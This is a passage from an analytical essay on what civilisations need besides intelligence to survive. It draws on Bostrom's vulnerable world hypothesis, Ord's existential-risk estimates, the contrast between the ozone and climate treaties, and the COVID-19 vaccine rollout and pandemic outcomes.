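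Bostrom's controversial remedies include effective global governance and preventive policing strong enough to stop almost any individual, which could mean watching everybody all the time. Bostrom acknowledges that a government with such powers could become a permanent tyranny. That is also very close to the nightmare Verdon said he would rather die than allow. Anyone who rejects these remedies still needs another way to deal with cheap weapons of mass destruction.

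If the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, intelligence without better institutions is not enough for survival and adds to the danger. A more intelligent civilisation would invent technologies faster, and would sooner discover one that could destroy it unless its defences and institutions improved at least as quickly.

### Ord's estimates and what survivors can infer

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance that various dangers would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. These are some of his figures.

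| Danger | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| All natural risks together | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| AI with goals that conflict with humanity's | 1 in 10 |
| All human-made risks together | 1 in 6 |

By these numbers, human-made risk is more than 1,600 times as great as natural risk. The asteroid figure is far below Sagan and Ostro's one in 5,000, partly because Ord counts only catastrophes from which humanity would never recover, and partly because surveys have since found nearly all the largest asteroids and shown that none of them is about to hit Earth. Founders Pledge quotes Ord's view that people handle asteroid risk better than any other existential risk.

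The estimate of natural risk is supported by data. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 3,000 centuries. If natural dangers had a 1% chance of killing everyone in each century, the chance of lasting this long would be less than one in a trillion (0.99 multiplied by itself 3,000 times). At one in 1,000 per century it would be about 5%, and at one in 10,000 about 74%. So the true risk is probably well below one in 1,000 per century.

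The estimates of human-made risk have no such record behind them. Ord says they are his own judgements, accurate at best to within a factor of a few. Others give lower figures. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster (somebody with an excellent record of predicting world events) put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert at 6%. Extinction is a narrower category than Ord's, which explains some of the gap between these figures and his one in six. But even 1% is a hundred times his figure for all natural risks, so his ranking of human-made risks above natural ones doesn't depend on accepting one in six.

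Calculating risk from past survival is unreliable because a disaster that kills everybody leaves nobody to record it. Every living civilisation therefore has a history without such a disaster, however dangerous its past was. For natural risks, other species provide a check. Mammal species are often said to last about a million years, or one extinction per 10,000 centuries, which agrees with Ord's estimate. Mayr's average of 100,000 years gives one per 1,000 centuries, still far below the total human-made risk.

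No other species has had nuclear weapons, so that check isn't available for nuclear risk. If 1,000 civilisations each had a 0.1% yearly risk of destroying themselves in a nuclear war, and another 1,000 each had a 2% risk, about 923 of the first group and 199 of the second would survive 80 years, and their histories would look equally peaceful. Someone in a surviving civilisation who initially thought the two risks equally likely might now put the chance of living in the safer kind at 923 out of 1,122, or 82%. On this view, survival is fairly weak evidence of safety.

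Some philosophers think our survival so far is no evidence about the danger, because only survivors can ask the question. Teruji Thomas argues against this view in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). The dispute matters less for nuclear war than for extinction, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors who knew that one had happened.

Near misses give more information about the risk, but it is hard to interpret. Suppose there have been ten alarms like Petrov's. If each had a 10% chance of ending in war, the chance of getting through all ten would be 35%. If each had a 1% chance, it would be 90%. In both cases, if no war followed, the record would show the same ten alarms. Nobody knows the number of alarms either, since governments keep most of them secret. Petrov's became public only in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

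## Ozone and carbon dioxide: similar knowledge, different incentives

The damage people have done to the atmosphere is much better documented than nuclear near misses, which are hard to learn from because governments keep most of them secret. Scientists published warnings about the ozone layer and carbon dioxide in open journals decades ago, and some of them worked on both problems. Robert Watson led international ozone assessments before he chaired the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. Susan Solomon worked out much of the chemistry behind the Antarctic ozone hole and later co-led the IPCC's 2007 report on the physical science.

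Governments have since got rid of nearly all the chemicals that destroy ozone. In *Ozone layer recovers, limiting global warming by 0.5 Celsius*, Braun (2023) reported that Petteri Taalas, then head of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), called this effort a precedent for climate action, but carbon dioxide emissions have so far kept rising.

### From spray cans to a treaty

Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases that were poisonous or flammable. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were a clever replacement because they were neither. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans, foams and air conditioners as well.

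In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what happens to CFCs after they are released. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a loose oxygen atom, and can then react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules this way. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, which causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

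Intelligence was necessary here, since nobody can see or feel the ozone layer thinning, but luck also helped. Paul Crutzen, who shared the Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that industry could have used bromine instead of chlorine. Bromine is far more destructive to ozone, and he thought using it would have caused an ozone hole everywhere, in every season, by the 1970s, before chemists knew enough to explain it.

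The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but estimates of the danger kept changing. The US National Academy of Sciences projected an eventual ozone loss of about 16% in 1979 and only 2% to 4% in 1984. In 1985, British scientists at Halley research station reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring. The models behind the Academy's figures had not predicted a loss like this. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) lists each year's lowest reading in Dobson units, which measure the total ozone overhead. Before 1979 nobody had recorded a value below 220. The lowest reading was 194 in 1979, 124 in 1985 and 73 in 1994.

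Governments agreed to act on ozone loss before they fully understood it. The Montreal Protocol, adopted on 16 September 1987, required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. When it was signed, scientists were still flying research aircraft into the ozone hole to find its cause. They announced their first results, which pointed to chlorine, two weeks later.

They then tightened the treaty several times. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC use completely, and in 1992 they brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996. They also decided to phase out the first substitutes, HCFCs, which harm ozone less than CFCs do. In the 2016 Kigali Amendment, they agreed to cut the next substitutes, HFCs, which don't deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases.

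The world has phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) reports the UN's 2022 projection that ozone will return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) gives a slightly later estimate for the Antarctic hole, the 2070s. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year.

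The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the recovery. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in decades, and the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years because unusually strong winds around Antarctica trapped cold air over it. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimates that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if the air had held as much ozone-destroying material as it did in 2000.

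### Ninety years of warnings about carbon dioxide

Research on carbon dioxide and warming began much earlier. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 5°C to 6°C. Guy Callendar, a British engineer, argued in 1938 that the warming had already begun. Charles Keeling started measuring carbon dioxide on a Hawaiian volcano in 1958, and its concentration in the air has since risen from about 315 parts per million to above 425.

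In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences asked a group led by the meteorologist Jule Charney to check the early computer models. The Charney report estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would cause about 3°C of warming, give or take 1.5°C. The IPCC's best estimate in 2021 was also 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C. The main estimate for carbon dioxide was therefore steadier than the one for ozone in the years before the Montreal Protocol.

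Scientists had measured a hole in the ozone layer by 1987, while the IPCC didn't report a discernible human influence on the climate until 1995. That difference could explain why governments acted on ozone first, but not why carbon dioxide emissions kept rising for three decades after 1995.

Governments signed a climate convention in 1992 that set no binding cuts. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol required rich countries to cut their emissions by about 5% from 1990 levels, but required no cuts from China or India. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, every country chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it.

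Fossil fuels and cement released about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, according to the Global Carbon Project, which was a record and roughly two-thirds more than in 1990. In November 2026, the annual UN climate summit in Antalya ended without its main political decision for the first time since 2009. Hindustan Times' *COP31 failure represents a serious setback for global climate action* reports that the United States had left the Paris Agreement in January and sent no delegation. The European Union, Britain and several of the countries most vulnerable to warming rejected a final text that didn't mention fossil fuels.

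The delegates had a forecast. The rejected text acknowledged that warming would pass 1.5°C within a few years and would reach about 2.6°C even if every country carried out its current plans. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, they settled 36 other items, including rules for carbon markets and further talks on finance. They could not agree on the fuels that cause most of the warming.

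### A problem that understanding doesn't solve

In a collective action problem, each party gains by not contributing, though all would be better off if everyone contributed. Suppose two countries share an atmosphere, and each can cut its emissions or carry on as before. A cut by either country is worth 2 to each of them, but only the country that makes the cut pays for it. The table shows the result for one country if a cut costs 3 and if it costs 1.

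| This country | Cost 3, other cuts | Cost 3, other carries on | Cost 1, other cuts | Cost 1, other carries on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts | 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Carries on | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

If a cut costs 3, each country does better by not cutting. It gets 2 rather than 1 if the other cuts, and 0 rather than −1 if the other doesn't. So neither cuts and both get 0, though both would have got 1 if they had both cut. Neither has misunderstood anything, and two cleverer governments with the same interests would probably do the same. If a cut costs only 1, each country gains by cutting even if the other does nothing.

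Governments deal with each other repeatedly, so each can promise to cut emissions as long as the others do. This can work between two countries. Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, has argued since the 1990s that it works badly among nearly 200, because each country enforces the promise by threatening to pollute again, which would also harm itself.

### What the United States stood to gain

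The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared the payoffs in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). He used the US Environmental Protection Agency's estimates for ozone and a model by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer for climate.

| Policy | Benefits to the US | Costs to the US |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, with other countries | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |
| Same CFC cuts by the US alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion |
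| Kyoto Protocol | $12 billion | $325 billion |

On these figures, the United States would have gained about 65 times what it spent on cutting CFCs even if no other country had joined in. Kyoto would have cost it about 27 times what it gained. No American president had to be especially wise or generous to support the Montreal Protocol and avoid Kyoto. American policy fit these incentives. President Reagan, who generally disliked regulation, backed the Montreal Protocol. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy.

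The contrast between the numbers is much more reliable than the exact numbers. Most of the ozone benefit is the dollar value assigned to skin cancer deaths avoided over more than a century. Kyoto also looks bad partly because it was a small first step that left out most of the growth in emissions. Later research has generally found more damage from warming, and in 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency valued the harm from one tonne of carbon dioxide at about $190.

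The incentive problem remains even at that higher figure, because it includes harm to the whole world. A country that suffers a tenth of the damage would save itself only $19 by avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide. If that costs $50, the country that acts loses $31, even though the world as a whole gains a net $140.

The number of producers also mattered. A small group of chemical companies made nearly all the world's CFCs. DuPont, the largest, made about a quarter of them, but CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it could expect to sell the substitutes. Carbon dioxide comes from more than a billion vehicles and from power stations, steelworks and boilers in every country. A large oil-exporting country may also become much poorer if it stops selling fossil fuel.

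Having few producers also makes cheating easier to stop. In 2018 scientists discovered that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, were rising, apparently because of illegal production in northeast China. Governments then dealt with the problem, and according to *Cooling Paradox Must Be Addressed* (2021), emissions returned to their pre-2012 levels.

### Making it costly to stay out

American self-interest can't explain why almost every other country joined. Many poor countries used few CFCs, wanted more refrigerators and had more urgent problems than skin cancer. Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the treaty worked because its negotiators changed countries' incentives.

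They did it partly by restricting trade. Members of the Montreal Protocol could not trade CFCs with countries outside it, and later could not buy products containing CFCs from those countries. In the table, suppose a country that cuts also imposes a trade penalty of 1.5 on one that doesn't. With a cost of 3, carrying on while the other cuts now gives 0.5 instead of 2, less than the 1 from cutting. But if the other country also carries on, it imposes no penalty, and carrying on is still better than cutting.

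There are now two stable outcomes, one in which both countries cut and one in which neither does. Each wants to do what the other does, so the task is to get enough countries to move together. The Montreal Protocol did this by taking effect only after at least 11 countries, responsible for two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. Once enough countries have joined, the rest do better by joining than by staying out, which Barrett compares to tipping.

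Payments account for most of the remaining cooperation. Suppose a poor country would gain 0.5 from a cut that costs it 1, while a rich country would gain 2 from the same cut. If the rich country pays the poor one 0.75, the poor country gains 0.25 overall and the rich country gains 1.25. In 1990 the treaty's richer members set up the Multilateral Fund to pay for the switch in developing countries, which already had ten extra years to comply. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

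Doing this for carbon dioxide is much harder. The Multilateral Fund's record budget was $965 million for the three years from 2024 to 2026. Under the current climate goal, rich countries are to lead in raising at least $300 billion a year by 2035, according to Asianet Newsable's *Canada, UK Outline Climate Funding Plans as COP31 Talks Expose Divide* (2026). That is more than 900 times the fund's yearly budget.

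Trade penalties are also more difficult, because nearly all traded goods take some fossil energy to make. Nordhaus calculated in 2015 that a club of countries could hold together if it put a modest tariff on all imports from outsiders. The European Union has chosen a narrower charge on the carbon emitted in making a few imports, such as steel and cement. EIN Presswire's *WTO members consider enhanced transparency on trade and climate measures* (2026) describes Chinese complaints about the spread of different carbon standards. Trade provisions were also part of the deadlock in Antalya. Barrett doubts that countries would carry out penalties large enough to change carbon policy, since a trade war would hurt them too.

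### The same gases under two treaties

Ozone and carbon dioxide differ in so many ways that it is hard to say how much the treaties contributed to the difference in results. HFCs offer a better comparison because governments have tried to control them under both the Kyoto and Montreal Protocols. Kyoto covered HFCs, but it set no limits for developing countries and had no trade penalties, and HFC use kept growing. Under the Montreal Protocol's Kigali Amendment, countries agreed to cut consumption by about 80% by 2047, with payments for poorer members and, from 2033, restrictions on trade with countries that stay out. By November 2026, 176 of the protocol's 198 members had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%*. The US Senate, which had unanimously opposed a Kyoto-style treaty, approved the amendment by 69 votes to 27 in 2022.

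The comparison isn't perfect, because chemists had developed better substitutes by 2016 and American companies held patents on some of them. Climate Citizen's *Montreal Protocol continues to deliver on ozone reduction and climate* (2024) also reports that a delegate to the 2024 ozone talks said HFCs are easier to cut than carbon dioxide. Still, a similar group of countries with broadly the same knowledge about the same gases got much further under different incentives.

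The ozone treaty also fails in places, and incentives seem to explain some of those failures. Its drafters exempted ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because they assumed that only 0.5% would leak and that this use would decline. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) found that both assumptions were wrong. This use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6% now leaks, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

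At current rates, these leaks would delay recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years, to around 2073. This is much later than the UN assessment's date of 2040, probably because the 2073 estimate is based on chlorine and bromine in the air rather than on ozone itself. Governments discussed the exemption in November 2025 but could not agree on what to do (IISD, 2025). They had good data, an admired treaty and nearly forty years of practice, but the exempted chemicals go into products that industry wants to keep making.

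Funding is also getting tighter. KT Press cites estimates that the Multilateral Fund needs between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029. According to allAfrica, governments agreed on $695 million, of which only $360 million is new.

### Did better technology do the work?

Somebody who thinks intelligence is enough could instead argue that governments gave up CFCs because chemists found substitutes, and have failed to give up fossil fuels because engineers took longer to find cheap replacements. On this view, diplomacy followed the technology, and inventing better alternatives was always the best way to help the climate.

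The payoff table partly supports this argument. A cut is worth 2 to the country that makes it, so if inventors reduce its cost from 3 to 1.9, that country will cut without a treaty, a penalty or any trust in its neighbours. A reduction from 3 to 2.1 would not change its choice. Technology can therefore seem useless for decades and then work quite suddenly. If the clean option becomes outright cheaper than the dirty one, even people who don't care about the climate will choose it.

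Something like this is happening with solar power and batteries. The prices of solar panels and lithium-ion battery packs have fallen by around 90% or more since 2010. China's carbon dioxide emissions were roughly flat in 2024 and 2025, largely because it built so much clean power. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, down from the 3°C to 3.5°C expected when governments adopted the Paris Agreement. Incentives alone don't easily explain this progress, because the Paris Agreement has no penalties and the summits kept disappointing. Texas and Pakistan have both built a lot of solar power, mainly for reasons other than a treaty.

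But inventors respond to incentives as well. DuPont looked for CFC substitutes in the 1970s and largely stopped around 1980, when it seemed that regulation wasn't coming and customers wouldn't pay more for a safer chemical. It started again in 1986, as international limits became likely, and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if the market justified them. DuPont presumably resumed the search because its incentives had changed, not because its chemists had become more intelligent.

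Solar power has a similar history. For decades, panels were too expensive for ordinary use, but governments bought or subsidised them anyway. Japan paid households to install them in the 1990s, Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity from 2000, and Chinese manufacturers expanded to meet the demand. Panel costs fell 97% between 1980 and 2012, and *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik, 2018) attributes about 60% of that fall to policies that created a market.

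That finding supports part of each account. Solar power needed institutions, but not a working global treaty. A few governments acted for their own reasons, including jobs, energy security and the climate, and this made panels cheaper for everyone else. This is the best evidence in either case that intelligence can build whatever else survival requires, because better technology reduced how much international cooperation the problem required, though only after national governments had spent heavily for years on a technology that wasn't yet profitable.

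It was also late. About two-thirds of the carbon dioxide people have ever released from fossil fuels entered the air after the Charney report, and much of it will stay there for centuries. Cheap solar panels don't remove it, and they don't by themselves close a coal plant with thirty years left to run or eliminate the emissions from making cement. More intelligence in 1980 could perhaps have produced cheap panels by 1995, but somebody would still have had to pay for the factories.

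Some technology would create a different collective action problem. Aircraft could spray reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) lists this idea among the subjects of the new UN assessment because the particles could also affect ozone. Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated in 2018 that a programme would cost about $2.25 billion a year over its first 15 years, which dozens of governments could afford. Barrett had pointed out in 2008 that this reverses the usual problem, in which every country waits for the others to act. One country could change the climate for everybody, including neighbours who fear losing their rain. The particles fall out of the air within a year or two, so if the programme stopped, most of the warming it had offset would return within a decade or so.

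## COVID-19: fast vaccines, unequal survival

Governments had only weeks to respond to the coronavirus that appeared in Wuhan, China, at the end of 2019. COVID-19 is a good test of what survival needs besides intelligence, because scientists shared their knowledge unusually widely. China released the virus's genome in January 2020, and within four months of the first confirmed case researchers had published more than 16,000 articles, many of them free to read before peer review. Even so, death rates differed greatly between nearby countries. In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022), Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues estimate that by September 2021 the disease had killed more than four in every 1,000 people in Bulgaria, Namibia and Bolivia, but no more than two in every 1,000 in Turkey, Angola and Colombia.

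### Two days of design

The American company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) developed one of the first successful vaccines. Its mRNA carries instructions for building the spike, a protein on the surface of the virus. The recipient's cells make the spike, and the immune system learns to attack it.

According to Moderna, the partners settled on the vaccine's sequence on 13 January 2020, two days after China shared the genome. *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines* reports that the first volunteer received an injection 63 days later. The table shows the vaccine's progress from the genome to its authorisation in the United States.

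| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 11–13 January | 2 |
| Making, checking and shipping the first batch | 13 January–24 February | 42 |
| Preparing the first trial | 24 February–16 March | 21 |
| Early trials of safety and dose | 16 March–27 July | 133 |
| Large trial, up to the first result | 27 July–16 November | 112 |
| Final checks and review | 16 November–18 December | 32 |

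Designing the vaccine took two of the 342 days. If the design had been instant and nothing else had changed, authorisation would have come on 16 December instead of 18 December.

But the two days depended on years of earlier work. According to NIH's *Researchers Publish Encouraging Early Data on COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020), the team modified a design based on its experience with the original SARS virus. By 2017 researchers had found that changing two of the spike's building blocks holds it in a shape that provokes a better immune response. Others had spent two decades learning to stabilise mRNA and deliver it into cells inside tiny droplets of fat. So intelligence contributed far more than two days of work, but a great many people had done most of the thinking before anyone knew which virus it would be needed for.

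More thinking could not have shortened every stage. The large trial had 30,000 volunteers, half of whom received a placebo, and the researchers had to wait for enough of them to fall ill. By mid-November there were 95 cases, 90 of them in the placebo group, so the vaccine had prevented about 94% of cases (1 − 5/90). If the virus had been ten times rarer, the same evidence would have taken roughly ten times as long to collect. Trials of drugs designed by AI involve the same wait. In March 2020, some scientists proposed a quicker test that would infect vaccinated volunteers on purpose, but nobody used it to approve the first vaccines.

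Vaccines normally take a decade or more to develop. The chemical engineer Michael King (2024), in *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race*, explains how companies and regulators got this down to less than a year. Companies overlapped trials they would usually run one after another, and began mass production before they knew whether their vaccines worked. Regulators reviewed the data as it came in. This was expensive, and a failed trial would have left warehouses full of useless doses. Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues (2026), in *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year*, put the cost of developing and delivering the vaccines at $79.4 billion. More than half of that went to advance purchase agreements, which moved much of the risk from companies to governments.

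### Making enough doses

By the end of 2021, regulators somewhere in the world had authorised 32 COVID-19 vaccines. King argues that only five reached enough people in time to substantially reduce deaths, and that their makers shared an ability to scale up production quickly.

Novavax is the clearest example of a company with a good vaccine design but no factory. It had a candidate vaccine by 8 April 2020 and reported 90% efficacy in June 2021. But it had never brought a vaccine to market, and it had sold its only plant in 2019 after an earlier vaccine failed. It had to transfer its process to factories in several countries, and the purity of their output varied. The World Health Organization (WHO) and European regulators didn't authorise the vaccine until 20 December 2021. By then Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech had made about three billion doses of theirs. Pfizer could move skilled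 staff to the project and convert factories it already had. It didn't have time to develop bigger machines for wrapping mRNA in fat, so it ran many small ones side by side.

The US government aimed to have 300 million vaccine doses by January 2021, but Americans received only about 31 million by the end of that month. In *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career and Leadership*, Fauci, who led the American infectious disease institute during the pandemic, considers a proposal to produce the next vaccine within 100 days. He thinks researchers could probably have a promising vaccine in a trial by then, and perhaps some evidence that it works. He is much less hopeful about making enough for everybody.

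### The countries that looked best prepared

In October 2019, a few weeks before the outbreak, two American research organisations and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index. It scored 195 countries in six categories: outbreak prevention, detection, rapid response, health system, compliance with international norms, and vulnerability to biological threats. The United States came first and Britain second. *A Retrospective Global Assessment of Factors Associated With COVID-19 Policies* notes that in 2020 the United States reported one of the world's highest numbers of cases per person.

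The index did poorly for other countries too. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, compared scores with deaths per million up to July 2020 and found a weak correlation of 0.31, in the wrong direction. Countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths.

Part of the explanation is that better-prepared countries recorded infections and deaths more completely, as Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) found in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*. If two countries each lose 1,000 people per million, but one records 90% of the deaths and the other 30%, the first will appear to have done three times as badly. Wealthy countries also have older populations, and the virus reached many of them early because their people travel a lot.

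The timing of the comparison also matters. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) looked at the major European Union countries and Britain. Early in the pandemic, higher scores went with more deaths (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 higher scores went with fewer deaths (−0.55). Vaccines may explain some of this reversal, since well-organised health systems can deliver them faster.

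Several of Ledesma's co-authors had reported in 2023 that better-prepared countries had lower death rates after adjustment for age and missing records. Some of them work for one of the organisations behind the index, which is a reason for caution but doesn't make them wrong. Bollyky and colleagues also adjusted for both factors but found no link. The index probably measures real preparations, such as laboratories and written plans, but leaders can ignore even excellent plans.

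### Trust in government and in other people

Bollyky and colleagues made the broadest attempt to find out what did matter. They studied 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021, and analyzed infections per person separately from the share of infected people who died.

They first adjusted for differences that governments could do little about during the pandemic. For infections, these were the season, altitude, population density, national income and likely earlier exposure to related viruses. For deaths among the infected, they included age, body weight, smoking, air pollution, lung disease and cancer. Then they tested the adjusted figures against 28 measures of preparedness, health care, government and society. With so many tests, one or two would look significant by luck, so they required a p-value below 0.0018 instead of the usual 0.05.

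Neither the preparedness indices nor the measures of health-care capacity predicted either outcome. Countries had fewer infections if more people trusted the government, more people said that most others can be trusted, and there was less corruption. If the link is causal, raising trust in government everywhere to at least Denmark's level would have prevented 12.9% of the world's infections. Raising trust in other people to that level would have prevented 40.3% (range 24.3% to 51.4%), cutting infections over the period from about 433 to roughly 259 per 1,000 people.

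Trust in science had no significant association with infections or deaths, and neither did general measures of state capacity, such as how well people rate public services. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic scored low on preparedness and health care but kept their adjusted infection and death rates low. Bollyky and colleagues conclude that a high ranking has "not only been insufficient for success in this pandemic, but also unnecessary". However, corruption is arguably a measure of state capacity too, and a poor overall rating for public services may hide good performance in the one service that mattered.

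Trust plausibly mattered because staying at home or wearing a mask is a small collective action problem, in which one person's effort achieves little if the neighbours don't do the same. People who expect their neighbours to cooperate have more reason to cooperate themselves. Among richer countries, those with more trust also vaccinated more of their people.

### Why the correlation may mislead

Trust may result from success as well as cause it. Some of the trust surveys date from as late as 2021, when people had already seen how their governments coped.

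Bollyky and colleagues also report that low trust between people goes closely with inequality and corruption. They tested each measure on its own, so the apparent effect of trust may reflect the effects of the other two. Surveys in China find high trust in both the government and other people, and the country had only about one infection per 1,000 people. But it kept the virus down with strict quarantines and closed borders, which few people could have ignored even if they trusted nobody.

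The proposed explanation is also incomplete. The link between trust and infections appeared in the first ten months, before mass vaccination, so trust should have worked through behaviour. But Bollyky and colleagues used smartphone data to measure how much people cut their movements, and found a clear association only with corruption, not with trust. Trust may have affected behaviour that phones don't record, such as wearing masks or staying away from others when sick, but nobody has shown that it did. The background factors left about 60% of the variation in infections unexplained.

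Other studies have found mixed evidence. In 2023 several members of the same team compared American states, which had the same federal government and the same vaccines. States with more trust between people again had fewer infections and deaths, though poverty and education also mattered. Timothy Lenton and colleagues (2022) found that cases and deaths fell faster after a peak in more trusting countries. Every country where over 40% of people trusted others brought the virus almost completely under control at some point, but so did several less trusting ones. Frank Elgar and colleagues (2020), however, found that during the first months, countries with more trust between people had more deaths, while those with more confidence in state institutions had fewer.

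Stronger evidence comes from comparing the same places before and after a policy. Olivier Bargain and Ulugbek Aminjonov (2020) found that when European governments imposed lockdowns, people in regions with more political trust cut non-essential trips by more. Trust therefore probably has some effect. The 40% figure is much less certain, and Bollyky and colleagues caution that their study wasn't designed to identify causes.

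Even high trust among citizens doesn't determine what a government will ask of them. Swedes and Norwegians trust their fellow citizens about equally, but Sweden chose looser restrictions and reported about ten times as many COVID-19 deaths per person as Norway in 2020.

### How many lives did the vaccines save?

Estimates of how many deaths the vaccines prevented vary widely. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) modelled 185 countries and territories and estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths between December 2020 and December 2021. The estimate rose to 19.8 million when it was based on excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in a normal year) to allow for missing records. *Global estimates of lives and life-years saved by COVID-19 vaccination during 2020-2024* (Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues, 2025) put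 the number at 2.5 million over almost four years, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million.

These totals understate the gap, because only about 1.1 million of Ioannidis's 2.5 million fall before the Omicron variant spread at the end of 2021. Watson and colleagues' lower estimate for roughly the same period is 13 times as high.

Both studies had to estimate what would have happened without vaccines. Watson and colleagues reran their model without vaccines but kept the other influences on transmission the same, including changes in people's behaviour. England, for example, lifted most of its restrictions in July 2021 because so many people had been vaccinated. In the model without vaccines, England still lifts them, and the virus spreads through a population with much less protection. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try to predict how governments and the public would have reacted.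 Many people would have stayed at home and many governments would have kept restrictions, so fewer people would have died than in the model, though this would have done serious harm in other ways.

Ioannidis and colleagues used simple multiplication instead. For each age group,

lives saved = people vaccinated × share who would have caught the virus × death rate if infected × protection against death

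Ioannidis and colleagues assume that, among people over 70 who live at home and got vaccinated before catching the virus, 20% would have caught it before Omicron, 1.8% of those would have died, and vaccination prevented 75% of the deaths. For a million such people, that gives 1,000,000 × 0.20 × 0.018 × 0.75 = 2,700 lives saved. If 80% would have caught it, the total is 10,800.

Their other assumptions also lower the total. They assume lower death rates than Watson and colleagues did, and less protection from vaccines, because it fades over time. They also leave out any protection that vaccinated people gave to others, but this explains only part of the gap, since Watson and colleagues attribute 4.3 million of their 19.8 million to it. In EATG's *New study shows millions saved by COVID vaccination*, Ioannidis attributes the higher estimates to the great enthusiasm about vaccines in 2021.

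Regional studies suggest that Ioannidis's estimate of the lives saved by vaccines is too low. He and his colleagues cite one study that found 1.6 million lives saved in 34 European countries and territories by March 2023, and another that found about 1.2 million in Latin America and the Caribbean by May 2022. These two figures together exceed his main worldwide estimate, even without the United States or India. *Evaluation of Effectiveness of Global COVID-19 Vaccination Campaign* found more than 1.5 million in just 12 countries before mid-November 2021, compared with his 1.1 million worldwide. But the European figure also suggests that Watson and colleagues' estimate of at least 4.3 million, for a somewhat larger European region in a single year, may be too high. The true number is probably several million, and it depends heavily on what people would have done without vaccines.

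### Who got the doses

The next table uses Watson and colleagues' estimates based on excess deaths. WHO wanted every country to vaccinate 40% of its people by the end of 2021. The last column shows how many more deaths meeting that target would have prevented.

| Countries by income | Fully vaccinated by 8 December 2021 | Deaths prevented per 10,000 people | Further deaths prevented at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
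| High | 68.8% | 66 | 20 |
| Upper-middle | 50.1% | 37 | 51,000 |
| Lower-middle | 29.8% | 22 | 348,000 |
| Low | 3.6% | 3 | 200,000 |

Ninety-six countries and regions missed the target. Meeting it would have saved about 599,000 lives. Meeting the lower target of 20% that COVAX, the vaccine-sharing scheme, set for poorer countries would have saved about 157,000. These estimates come from the same model as the 19.8 million, so if that total is too high, they probably are too.

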